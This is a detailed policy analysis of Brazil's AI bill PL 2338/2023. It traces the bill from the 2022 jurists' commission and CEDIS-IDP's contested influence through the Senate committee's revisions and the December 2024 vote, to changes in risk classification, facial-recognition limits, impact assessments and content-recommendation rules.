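# CEDIS-IDP and Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023, from the jurists' draft to Senate approval

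## From the jurists' commission to the Senate bill

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it on 3 May 2023, and the Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In August 2026 a special committee there was still waiting for its rapporteur's report, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on the bill.

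The bill's text began with a commission of jurists that worked through 2022. Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's report and proposes its text. She also directs the Centre for Law, Internet and Society (CEDIS) at IDP, a law school in Brasília. She links the bill to the centre, but the evidence does not support calling the bill the centre's work. Much of that evidence depends on dates.

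### CEDIS-IDP

The centre was active before the Senate took up the subject. By February 2021 Mendes and Danilo Doneda were coordinating it, according to IDP's *Edital para Seleção de Membros Voluntários* (2021), a call for volunteer researchers. The centre's stated aims were to do research, publish, hold events, and build a network of academics, government, business and civil society to defend rights and freedoms online.

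Both coordinators had a background in data protection. Mendes co-wrote the draft that became Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018, according to her IDP staff profile, *Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes*. Doneda had published a leading Brazilian book on the subject in 2006 and was the centre's director when he died in December 2022, as colleagues wrote in IDP's *Nota de Pesar* (2022). By May 2023 the school described Mendes as the centre's director.

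IDP gives no starting date for two other parts of the centre, so claims about their influence on the bill need more caution. One is LIA, a laboratory for AI governance and regulation that IDP describes as an initiative linked to CEDIS. The other is a technical chamber on innovation, which the centre runs with FIESP, the federation of industries of the state of São Paulo, according to IDP's *Projetos CEDIS*. LIA's publications include a study of global regulatory trends, a map of AI risks in the Brazilian judiciary and a note on deepfakes in the 2024 elections. None of this is evidence of influence on the text that the commission finished in December 2022. Work from 2023 or 2024 could have affected the Senate's later revisions, but only those that came after it.

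### The Chamber's bill and the search for a replacement

At the start of 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. Two came from senators, and the third, PL 21/2020 by deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was a light text of principles and guidelines that the Chamber had already passed. The Senate joined the three on 3 February 2022. Two weeks later, at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes, Pacheco created the jurists' commission to draft a substitute text that would fully replace all three. In *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) gave only a general reason, that he wanted a law of the highest technical quality.

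The commission's witnesses were more specific about what PL 21/2020 lacked. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, summarizes their testimony. Paulo Rená, of the research institute IRIS, objected that the bill had no method of oversight, such as impact analysis. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the institute IP.rec, pointed out that it had no sanctions for violations. Jamila Venturini, of the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, argued that declarations of principle were not enough to protect people, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

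Others liked the light approach. The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer wanted a law of principles and advised against spelling out rights in detail. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a law professor, was not sure that Brazil needed an AI bill. Most speakers, though, asked for concrete provisions, and the commission sided with them.

### How the commission worked

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, presided over the 18-member commission, and Mendes was its rapporteur. It began work on 30 March 2022 and held twelve hearing panels over four days in April and May, with more than 50 speakers. In June more than 20 foreign and international specialists, including European Commission officials and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took part in a two-day seminar. The commission also received 102 written contributions. At its request, the Senate's legislative consultants wrote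 a study of more than 600 pages on AI authorities in 31 OECD countries.

On 18 May the members split into five subgroups, coordinated by Clara Iglesias Keller (concepts and principles), Miriam Wimmer (rights and governance rules), Bruno Bioni (risk categories and impact assessment), Mariana Valente (measures for innovation) and Doneda (supervision and enforcement). When Mendes presented the draft on 1 December, she credited these five with producing chapters of it (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The members approved it unanimously that day, and Mendes then told them it was "a collective report" and not her own.

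The division of labour supports that remark. Bioni's subgroup produced the risk chapter, the part that most resembles foreign models. Bioni co-directs a different organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, and two of its researchers assisted him. The organisation publicly claimed a part in the drafting in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). CEDIS-IDP therefore has at least one rival for the credit, and Data Privacy Brasil has the better claim to the risk chapter.

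### Who had ties to the centre

Among the members, Mendes and Doneda had documented roles at CEDIS. Doneda may be the clearest link between the centre and a particular chapter, since he coordinated the subgroup on supervision while helping to run CEDIS.

IDP describes Keller as a professor at the school and a CEDIS researcher, but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether she held those posts in 2022. Another undated IDP page lists an unnamed director of the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, who is probably Wimmer. But that page also commemorates Doneda as a former director, so it dates from after his death and cannot establish a tie during the drafting.

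Two witnesses came from IDP. Tainá Aguiar Junquilho spoke on regulatory models as a professor at IDP and the University of Brasília. Bianca Kremer appeared for IDP and the organisation Coding Rights on 12 May, and Keller helped to moderate her panel, which covered transparency, human intervention and the correction of bias. IDP also names Kremer as coordinator of the latest edition of the centre's Privacy Lab, but gives no date. Both women therefore had posts at IDP in 2022, but this does not establish that either was working for CEDIS.

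### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about the centre's influence rest on three different kinds of material, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- **Commission text** is the final report and the draft inside it. It establishes what 18 people agreed to propose. It cannot by itself show which of them thought of a given clause.
- **A researcher's stated position** is testimony, an article or an interview. It shows what that person wanted and when. It counts for more if it came before the text changed and if few others were asking for the same thing.
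- **A publication by the centre** is a report or note that CEDIS or LIA issued under its own name. Only this kind can establish an institutional position.

Junquilho told the commission that the law should not consist only of principles, and the draft did go well beyond principles. But the final report quotes eleven other speakers making much the same point, so the draft's agreement with her view is weak evidence that her testimony caused the outcome.

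Mendes often spoke under affiliations other than CEDIS. The final report lists her as a professor at the University of Brasília and IDP and a visiting researcher at Goethe University in Frankfurt, but does not mention CEDIS. Data Privacy Brasil identified her only with the University of Brasília, and she has also spoken for the Brazilian bar association. What she said in those settings is evidence of her own views, but is not enough by itself to establish the centre's position.

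### Rights for affected people, duties that rise with risk

IDP's *Draft bill introduced to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), the school's notice of the bill, lists five pillars: principles, rights of affected people, risk classification, governance duties, and supervision and accountability. In December 2022, Mendes had listed three: rights, risk and governance. Both lists describe the same draft, and Mendes's shorter one focuses on its central design choice.

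Many AI laws set duties according to how dangerous a system is. The jurists' draft does this too, but it also bases some protections on how a system affects a particular person. Anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk level, has the right to know that it is in use and to request an explanation of its output. If the output has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone's interests, that person may also contest it and request human review. If the effects could be irreversible, or could endanger life or physical safety, a human must make the final decision.

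The duties on companies and public bodies follow a separate scale, based on a system's risk. The supplier must make a preliminary assessment of that risk before the system reaches the market or enters service. The draft bans excessive-risk systems, such as illegitimate or disproportionate universal social scoring by the state. It allows high-risk systems, which it identifies by a list of uses, but attaches extra duties to them. One of these is an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents possible harms to people's rights and ways to reduce them.

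If a bank used AI to score loan applicants, a rejected applicant could ask which factors and data affected the decision, and the bank would have 15 days to answer, extendable once. The applicant could then contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. Credit scoring is also on the high-risk list, so the system would need testing, automatic logs and an impact assessment. A music recommender is not on the list, so it would not need an impact assessment, but its users could still ask for an explanation.

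Liability for damage also depends on risk. If a high-risk system causes harm, the company that supplies or uses it is liable without proof of fault, in proportion to its part in the harm. For lower-risk systems, the draft presumes the company is at fault, but the company can rebut this. The Consumer Defence Code's strict and joint liability still governs harm to consumers, as Mendes told the commission.

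The commission denied that this combination forces a choice between protecting people and encouraging innovation. It argued that clear duties and a known supervisor make the law predictable, which also helps companies. That is plausible for a firm that knows which category its product falls into, but less obviously true for one that must answer individual requests about every system it runs.

### The comparison with the EU AI Act

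The commission wrote that its proposal "is not and should not be a legal transplant of foreign norms". A year later, Mendes and Beatriz Kira of the University of Sussex addressed the point in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023). They accept that the bill "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects", listing an OECD-style definition of AI, risk-based duties, a similar set of high-risk uses, and bans on practices such as social scoring.

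In their view, Brazil stands apart because the bill gives individuals rights, with courts and agencies to enforce them, and adds rules on civil liability. They tie this to the country's inequality and report that 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. The draft takes its definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had given constitutional rank.

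The denial that the draft was transplanted from European law is hard to sustain for the risk provisions. The draft's three bans, on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by the state, all have counterparts in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, as do its limits on live biometric identification by police. Its list of five things that a human supervisor must be able to do matches Article 14 of that proposal almost item by item. The draft usually calls individuals *pessoas naturais*, the Brazilian term, but some clauses of the risk chapter use *pessoas singulares*, the term in Portugal and in the Portuguese versions of EU law. Whoever drafted those clauses seems to have worked directly from the European text.

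The claim is much more accurate on rights and liability. The 2021 proposal had no chapter of rights for affected people, and it left compensation to other laws. The contrast is still smaller than Mendes and Kira suggest. EU data protection law already let people contest certain automated decisions and obtain human intervention, and the final AI Act of 2024 included a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. Brazil's draft put such rights in the AI law itself and applied the right to an explanation at every level of risk.

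Critics who call the text a European import are partly right. An article on RedeGN, a Brazilian news site, described the jurists' draft as strongly inspired by the EU's "criticised" AI Act. That description fits the risk chapter well, but not the rights chapter. Mendes herself came close to conceding the point about risk in December 2022, when she told the commission that grading by risk was a feature of all the regulation then under way.

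### What Pacheco changed

The commission delivered its report on 6 December 2022, and Senado Federal (2022) ordered that it join the files of the three older bills. The draft had no bill number of its own until Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May. (At the August 2026 hearing the chair gave the date as 13 May, but IDP's notice from that month has Wednesday the 3rd.)

Pacheco changed almost nothing. Both versions have 45 articles in the same order, and the edits correct spelling, numbering and grammar. One edit could matter in practice. The draft let the supervisory authority add uses to the risk lists if, among other criteria, a system had high potential for "material and moral" harm. The bill changed this to "material or moral", so on its face either kind is enough. Nothing in Pacheco's explanation suggests that he meant to change policy.

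The accompanying statement differs more from the commission's. Pacheco reused long passages from the commission's statement, including the claim that rights and innovation do not conflict. He left out the sentence rejecting a legal transplant from abroad and a passage describing racism as a central part of Brazil's structural inequality. Neither omission changed a legal rule, since the articles on discrimination stayed the same.

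The bill that entered the Senate was essentially the jurists' draft, so later changes are fairly easy to trace. Most of them came through the CTIA, the temporary committee that the Senate created on 15 August 2023, with Gomes as rapporteur.

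## The Senate committee's revisions and the December 2024 vote

The CTIA had 120 days to examine the jurists' draft and the related bills, but took nearly sixteen months. Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party, chaired it, and its vice-president was Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been science minister in the previous government. Gomes became rapporteur on 23 August 2023. He and Pontes both belonged to the PL, the largest opposition party, but wanted different bills.

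A rapporteur in the Senate collects amendments from colleagues and recommends whether to accept each one in full, in part or not at all. If the changes are large, the rapporteur attaches a substitute text, which formally counts as an amendment. Once senators adopt it, the substitute replaces every article of the bill, but the bill keeps its number and original author. PL 2338/2023 therefore still lists Pacheco as its author, although the Senate passed Gomes's text. This procedure gives the rapporteur considerable power, because a senator who dislikes a clause must persuade the rapporteur to change it or win a separate vote.

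### The jurists before the committee

The committee opened its public hearings on 17 October 2023 with five members of the jurists' commission. The transcript, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), shows that Mendes spoke first, by video, and that Fabrício da Mota Alves, Bioni, Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra were to follow, with about ten minutes each.

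Mendes argued that people design AI systems and the systems fail as people do, so the law must provide ways to correct the errors. Her example was an Amazon recruitment system that learned from a history of hiring men and discriminated by gender. To show why duties should rise with risk, she contrasted a spam filter with facial recognition that can lead to someone's arrest. Alves told the senators that the jurists had built on PL 21/2020, the Chamber's lighter bill, so it was a mistake to treat it as a rival.

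The jurists spoke first at the hearing and put their case directly to the rapporteur, who took over the chair when Pontes left after Mendes's talk. Mendes gave better evidence of their access in her greetings, when she thanked an adviser to Gomes with whom, she said, the jurists had worked very intensively during the commission. The contact continued, and in April 2024 Gomes thanked Mendes, Bioni and Alves by name for their help "in all phases of collaboration", as Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records.

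Members of the jurists' commission had this access, but it is harder to say that CEDIS-IDP did. When Mendes listed the posts she held at the October hearing, she included one on IDP's professional master's course but did not mention the centre.

IDP had only a small part in the later hearings. Junquilho appeared on 31 October 2023 as an IDP professor, one of nine speakers on elections and disinformation. The Senate's record of Pacheco's bill lists no speaker from IDP at the committee's four hearings in 2024. Viana introduced no one from IDP when he read out the 14 invited speakers at the plenary debate of 11 June 2024, according to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). The list did include Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil. Mendes attended the debate, where a member of the National Council of Justice greeted her and a "Dra. Tainá Aguilar", presumably Junquilho,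 as colleagues in his working group on AI in the courts.

### Pontes's lighter alternative

Pontes filed his own substitute text on 28 November 2023. It dropped the chapters on the rights of affected people and on governance, along with the algorithmic impact assessments.

He had warned at the October hearing against a very restrictive law that would be out of date the day after publication. In April 2024 he argued more fully to the committee that not using AI is riskier for Brazil than using it, because other countries will develop the technology anyway and Brazil would then depend on theirs. He added that a country has to understand AI systems to deal with discrimination and other ethical problems in them, and that it gains this understanding by building and running them. He wanted the law to set out what will still hold in ten years, such as protection of the individual, support for research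 and a method for judging risk. The technical analysis of risk would need constant review, since a change in the technology can turn a low-risk use into a high-risk one.

Mendes and Kira called his text a setback in an article published that December. They were most surprised by the loss of impact assessments, which they described as "the foundation of any risk-based approach". They also objected that the text separated innovation from human rights, and argued that Brazil needed a law that built constitutional values into decisions about AI.

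"Any" is too strong, since a law can also sort systems by risk with a fixed list of uses. But the objection is strong against Pontes in particular. If a system's risk can change from year to year, someone has to keep checking it, and an impact assessment is one way to do that. His argument supports flexible risk categories much better than removing the assessments.

Mendes and Kira hoped Gomes's forthcoming version would include rules for generative AI, a more detailed risk classification and clearer procedures for exercising rights.

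### Gomes's successive texts

Gomes published a preliminary text in April 2024 and revised it until the day of the committee's vote. The table uses the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill to show how many amendments he recommended accepting at each stage.

| Date in 2024 | Form | Accepted in full | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Preliminary text | – | – |
| 7 June | First formal report | 1 | 3 |
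| 18 June | New report | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | Revision | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | Revision | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December | Revision | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December | Revision, approved that day | 27 | 58 |

These figures are crude because one accepted amendment only renumbered articles and the December lists include one amendment in both columns. They are still useful for seeing whose proposals Gomes accepted and when.

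The text of 24 April kept the rights in Pacheco's bill and added chapters on generative AI and public support for innovation, a simplified regime for smaller companies, and exemptions for some research and open-source software that was not high-risk. Gomes described the text as a synthesis of Pacheco's bill and PL 21/2020, and credited the innovation chapter to both the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. Banks, health companies and technology firms had pressed for a larger role for existing regulators. The Ministry of Culture had taken part in talks on protecting artists.

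The first formal report, on 7 June, adopted Senator Vanderlan Cardoso's proposal to label audiovisual material made with AI. It also accepted parts of three other amendments, including Pontes's substitute. Gomes listed that substitute as partly accepted in every later version, but the chapter on rights and the impact assessments stayed in the bill.

Eleven days later Gomes presented a new report that leaned towards civil society. He accepted 16 amendments in full, nine of them written by Senator Alessandro Vieira, on subjects such as prohibited uses, public participation and the training of workers. Vieira also got civil society speakers added to the July hearings. One of them, Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told senators on 2 July that the coalition supported the 18 June version, with criticisms, according to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre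 Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). She welcomed its total ban on autonomous weapons and civil society's place on an advisory council.

Guedes also answered the business case against the bill. Speakers the day before had compared the preliminary assessment to prior censorship, and she replied that the assessment does not stop anyone from developing or using a system. She cited a European Commission study's estimate that only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk. She also recalled that opponents of Brazil's consumer code had predicted the same economic harm in the early 1990s.

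Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised a more practical difficulty at the same hearing. AI systems change constantly, sometimes more than once a day, so it is unclear which version a long-term duty covers. He feared that repeated impact assessments and human supervision could cost more than running the system. Guedes's figures suggest that few systems would carry the heavy duties, but Meira was worried about the cost for those that do.

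Gomes read out his next revision on 4 July, after three days of hearings that Pontes had requested. He accepted five more amendments in full, from Cardoso and from Senators Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira and Izalci Lucas. Rogério still asked the committee to postpone the discussion and the vote, and it put the bill off on 9 July. CNI sent its technology director to the 1 July hearing and a lawyer to a 4 September hearing on self-regulation and good practice.

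The revision of 28 November again made room for the bill's critics. Its five new full acceptances came from Pontes, Rogério, Oliveira and Lucas.

The largest changes came between 28 November and 3 December, when the number of partly accepted amendments doubled from 29 to 58. Gomes took up 34 amendments that he had not accepted in any form earlier, half of them written by Rogério, Pontes and Senator Mecias de Jesus. He also downgraded four amendments from full to partial acceptance, two from Vieira and two from senators of the PT, the president's party. Vieira did gain full acceptance for an amendment on generative AI. Overall, though, the December changes mainly benefited senators who wanted a lighter law, whereas June's had mainly benefited Vieira and the senators who sided with him on civil society's demands.

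By the time of the vote, Gomes had removed worker protections that an earlier version contained, as one of the concessions made to pass the bill. In April he had promised special attention to workers' education, health and safety, and the trade union federation CUT had sent a lawyer to the 2 July hearing. Vieira's amendment on training remained on the accepted list to the end, but a promise to encourage training places a much lighter burden on employers than a rule about how they may use AI on their staff.

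### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The committee postponed its 3 December meeting to 5 December. On the morning of the vote, Gomes accepted in full one more amendment, from Senator Rogério, who had tried to delay the bill in July. The committee then approved the text and asked the full Senate to treat it as urgent.

The government wanted the bill finished in 2024. According to Senado Federal, Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled relations with Congress, told the committee in April that the law should be a legacy of Pacheco and Chamber president Arthur Lira, whose terms would both end early the next year. He also argued that AI did not divide government from opposition, citing Gomes, who had been a leader for the previous government.

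Senators filed on the floor 45 amendments to the committee's text, on top of the 198 the committee had received. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. Three parties also requested separate votes on amendments: the PL on one by Carlos Portinho, the PT on one by Rogério Carvalho and others, and the Progressistas on one by Amin. None of these requests was still pending when the Senate voted.

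Government and opposition parties both gave up their last chance to change the text, which suggests they had already settled the terms. The main concession to the opposition was to take content-recommendation systems off the high-risk list. In return, the government kept the bill's rights, duties and supervisory system largely intact.

The Senate approved the substitute text on 10 December by a symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those in favour to remain as they are, without a roll call. Four senators had their opposition recorded: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. There is no tally, so more may have opposed it. The only change on the floor was to the wording of Article 44. No one proposed amendments in the supplementary round required for a substitute text, so it passed that stage without another vote. Seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020, were then archived.

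### Did the senators make the bill more rigid?

The bill grew from 45 articles to 80 in the Senate. In *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, Dalmoro (2025), a Senate employee and doctoral student, asked whether the additions moved the bill away from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of "responsive regulation". In this theory, a regulator begins with advice and persuasion and moves up to fines or suspensions only if a company resists. Dalmoro expected to find that the senators had made this approach harder.

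Dalmoro compared Pacheco's bill, Gomes's report of 7 June, the committee's text of 5 December and the final text. He used the IraMuteQ software to count words and map which ones occurred together, using 137 terms he had selected. He then compared the first and last texts directly on rights, risk, the supervisory authority and sanctions.

Dalmoro concluded that the senators kept the bill's focus on people, rights and risk but turned a text closer to general principles into a detailed, prescriptive one. The June report already had 74 articles. In his view, long lists of rules leave a regulator less room to adapt and encourage companies to do only the minimum. He found no overall reduction in rights and acknowledged that the final text had features that suit responsive regulation, such as self-regulation, codes of good practice and a stronger role for sectoral authorities.

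The text did grow, but Dalmoro's conclusion about rigidity is less secure. A word count does not distinguish strict duties from optional ones, and a bill can get longer while losing some of its stricter rules. The final text's sanctions also fit his conclusion badly. They range from a warning to a ban on processing certain databases, and the regulator must consider good faith, cooperation and repeat offences, which looks a lot like the graduated response that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Dalmoro also left out the versions of 18 June, 4 July and 28 November, so his method could easily miss a protection that Gomes added mid-year and removed in December.

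### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In mid-2026 the deputies put off their vote until after the October elections. If the Chamber amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate.

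## Risk classification and the duties on high-risk systems

The text that went to the Chamber classifies AI systems in the same sequence of steps as the jurists' draft, but the Senate changed each step. A company can first assess how risky its system is. It then checks whether the law bans the use and, if not, whether the use is on the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra duties. The table compares Pacheco's bill with the approved text, as published by Senado Federal (2024).

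| Step | Bill of May 2023 | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Art. 13: compulsory for every system | Art. 12: voluntary |
| Prohibited uses | Arts. 14–16: three bans, plus limits on live biometric identification | Art. 13: seven bans, one with broad exceptions |
| High-risk list | Art. 17: 14 uses | Art. 14: 12 uses, several with conditions |
| Adding high-risk uses | Art. 18: one central authority | Arts. 15–16: the SIA, including sectoral regulators |
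| Duties on high-risk systems | Arts. 19–21 | Arts. 17–18 and 21–23 |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Arts. 22–26 | Art. 25 onwards |
| Right to an explanation | Art. 8: any AI system | Art. 6: high-risk systems only |

Risk classification also determines which rights people have. Under Article 6 of the approved text, only people affected by high-risk systems have the right to an explanation, to challenge a result and to human review. Everyone else has only the rights in Article 5, which cover notice that AI is in use, data protection and freedom from unlawful discrimination. A company whose product is not on the high-risk list therefore avoids both the extra duties and most individual requests.

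Data Privacy Brasil found no change to the rights chapter between the November and December texts, so Gomes had made this cut by 28 November. He later told the committee that amendments from Pontes, Rogério and Oliveira had altered Article 6, but did not say how.

### The preliminary assessment

Under the 2023 bill, suppliers had to keep a record of this assessment even if they concluded that the system was not high-risk, and a fraudulent or incomplete assessment could bring penalties. Under the approved text, a company "may" carry out the assessment. If it does, regulators treat this as good practice and may give the company priority when they check whether its systems meet the rules.

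The business speakers who had likened the assessment to prior censorship got their way. Gomes's text of 28 November already made it optional.

Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted Gomes to state more plainly that the assessment was optional. In *Emenda Nº* 171, an amendment of 2 December, Jesus argued that the text contradicted itself. Article 12 made the assessment optional, but Article 25 still required developers of high-risk systems to give it to regulators. Another clause let regulators waive the assessment, although it was not mandatory. Gomes rejected the amendment, saying that he had already relaxed the rules considerably, according to the transcript of the committee's vote, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

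Jesus was right that the drafting is contradictory, and the contradiction is still in the approved text. Sectoral regulators can also ask for an assessment, which is then no longer voluntary.

Gomes thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede for its support on the day of the committee's vote, but the coalition did not accept this change. In August 2025 it argued that the assessment should be compulsory (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2025). It reasoned that Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so the duty would not affect innovation at all. That goes too far, since a start-up would still bear the cost at launch. But the cost should be modest, because the approved text defines the assessment as a simplified self-assessment and the coalition accepted that smaller firms could have lighter requirements at this stage.

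The high-risk duties apply whether or not a company has assessed its system. The main loss is that a company no longer has to write down why it considers its system low-risk, which makes mistakes harder for a regulator to find.

### Prohibited uses and facial recognition

The approved text extends the 2023 bill's bans to autonomous weapons, systems that help people produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and systems that use someone's personality or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. The 2023 bill had treated this last use as high-risk. The new ban overlaps with item X of the high-risk list, which still covers administrative authorities' use of profiling to predict offences. Regulators or courts will have to decide which profiling is banned and which is only high-risk.

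Live facial recognition in public places is also banned, with exceptions. Mendes gave it as her most serious example when she presented the bill to the CTIA in October 2023. She also listed the measures that riskier systems should have: documentation, tools for checking robustness and precision, data management and ways to make results explainable. All of these were in Article 20.

She also told senators that 90% of people arrested through facial recognition were Black, a figure Mendes and Kira later repeated. She credited it to a survey by Pablo Nunes, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Neither the testimony nor the article gives the number of arrests, the places covered or how the survey established race.

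The figure also does not measure how often the software picked the wrong person. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce a high share of Black arrestees with any tool, so judging the technology's own effect would require comparing these arrests with ordinary ones in the same places. Her argument for strict rules does not depend on that comparison, because if the figure is right, most of the people wrongly arrested will be Black unless the software is unusually accurate for them.

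The approved ban on continuous remote identification is weaker than the 2023 bill's. That bill let police use the technology only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorized it. Article 13 of the approved text no longer requires a separate law, and it requires a judge's prior authorization for criminal investigations and proceedings but not for every other exception. One new exception covers recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants. Police could plausibly use it to scan crowds for anyone with an outstanding warrant without a judge approving the cameras. Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024.

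The approved bill also regulates other biometric identification more lightly. The 2023 bill classed all of it as high-risk, but the only biometric entry on the approved high-risk list is emotion recognition. Public bodies must still carry out an impact assessment before using biometrics to identify people.

### The high-risk list and its exceptions

The high-risk list no longer includes credit scoring, and assessing a person's risk of offending has moved to the list of banned uses. The remaining entries cover much the same areas as before, including hiring, essential services, emergency calls and border control, but several are narrower. In 2023 every health application counted as high-risk. Now a system that assists diagnosis or medical procedures counts only if it poses a significant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. AI used in student admissions counts only if it is a determining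 factor in the decision.

The entry on courts now applies only if there is a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law, and it excludes administrative work. LIA's map of AI risks in the judiciary covers a similar subject, but it is unclear whether it predates the vote.

In July 2024, Senator Vanderlan Cardoso argued for a narrower list in *Emenda Nº* 126. He wrote that a blade needs strict safety rules when used as a scalpel, but not when used in scissors that cut labels in the same hospital. He wanted the law to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and feared that blanket categories would make useful low-risk products too expensive. Gomes (2024) noted in his June report, *Parecer Nº , de 2024*, that Pontes's substitute had also measured risk by probability and impact. Article 14 now begins with a similar test.

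The blade argument is a good objection to the 2023 wording on health, which could have covered a clinic's appointment scheduler. Cardoso's other proposal, to exempt any listed use in which AI was not the sole basis for the outcome, was much riskier. It would have let an employer use software to rank every job applicant and avoid the rules by having a manager confirm the result.

Gomes accepted only part of the amendment. The final exception covers AI that neither influences nor determines a decision, or that performs a narrow procedural task. The employer's ranking software influences the decision, so it would still be high-risk. The consumer group Idec (2024) had objected to the exceptions in Article 14 of Gomes's April text.

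### The duties that follow

The approved text keeps the measures Mendes described but divides them between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. An employer with a high-risk recruitment system must document its life cycle, tests and human supervision. It must also record results in a way that allows checks for accuracy and discrimination. The developer must keep records of its own governance measures, test the system's security and provide information that helps people interpret the results. Both must act against discriminatory bias that could arise from the system's use.

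These duties are looser than in the 2023 bill. The approved text requires "reasonable efforts", and sectoral regulators can relax or waive some obligations. The 2023 bill required companies to check their data for gaps and human bias and to have an inclusive development team, whereas the approved article does not specify which anti-bias measures to use.

Companies can also do without human supervision if it would take disproportionate effort, as long as they put effective alternatives in place. This exemption, which was not in the 2023 bill, partly answers Wagner Meira's worry that supervision could cost more than running the system, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that their own systems are too expensive to supervise.

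The approved text still requires an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system. The 2023 bill listed nine things the assessment had to record, such as the number of people who might suffer harm and the results of tests for discrimination. It also required public participation when a company updated the assessment. The approved text sets a shorter minimum, covering risks and benefits for fundamental rights, measures to reduce the risks, and how effective those measures are. Companies can choose their own method and must publish the conclusions, subject to trade-secret protection, according to Data Privacy Brasil.

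Gomes said he had removed "excessive" assessment requirements in response to ten amendments, five of them from Pontes. Data Privacy Brasil reported that in November he had also dropped workers' right to take part in the assessments, at the request of the industry confederation CNI.

The approved text also gives public bodies fewer duties. The 2023 bill would have required them to consult the public before using a high-risk system and to publish preliminary assessments for systems at every risk level. The approved text drops the consultation and requires publication only for assessments of high-risk systems.

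### Generative AI and the other requests of December 2023

Of the three additions that Mendes and Kira had hoped for, the Senate partly delivered two, on generative AI and risk classification.

The 2023 bill had no specific rules for generative AI. The approved text requires AI-generated content to carry an identifier that helps people verify its origin, although creators of art and entertainment can put the notice in the credits or metadata. Developers of general-purpose or generative systems that pose systemic risk must also provide technical documentation and clear instructions. This gives companies that build on those systems some of the transparency that Mendes and Kira wanted.

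But in December Gomes deleted a broader duty that would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information before commercial release. Senator Humberto Costa objected that this duty was separate from policing fake news. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article should be able to rely on the information in it, whoever later shares the text.

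The risk classification became more detailed, since the list now describes when many uses count as high-risk, but most of that detail reduces the number of systems covered. The request on rights was met least, because the approved text replaces the 15-day limit for explanations with a "reasonable" time and leaves regulators to set the deadline.

### Content recommendation

Mendes and Kira also wanted Congress to discuss AI on social media. They noted that the EU had left recommendation systems off its high-risk list because the Digital Services Act covered the risks of large platforms. Brazil had no comparable law, and its platform bill, PL 2630/2020, had stalled.

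The 2023 bill did not list large-scale content recommendation as high-risk. Gomes had added it by 28 November 2024, in an entry on AI in internet applications. On 2 December Rogério, Jesus and Lucas filed amendments to delete the entry, and Gomes removed it in his text of 3 December. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, named Google, Meta and CNI among the bill's opponents that week.

Gomes said he removed the entry because it was too generic, and that this imprecision could harm freedom of expression. He also removed risks to information integrity, free expression, democracy and political pluralism from the criteria for adding high-risk uses. On the morning of the vote he accepted one more amendment from Rogério, which became Article 77. It allows only a specific law to regulate online content in ways that may affect free expression, including through AI moderation and recommendation.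 Regulators therefore probably cannot put recommendation systems back on the list themselves.

The entry may well have been too broad, but Gomes had narrowed other broad entries by adding conditions. Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed doing the same here, by listing large-scale content distribution only where minors had access or the system affected their rights. Gomes rejected this because the bill already banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material, which is a different problem from what platforms recommend to teenagers.

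The free-expression argument is stronger. A regulator that reviews how a platform ranks political content could pressure it to demote lawful speech, even though high-risk status would have required platforms to document and test their systems, not to remove posts. A dedicated platform law could limit that power, which is a reasonable argument for Article 77. But Congress was not close to approving such a law, so the decision left a gap that the EU had already filled.

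### Who can add high-risk uses

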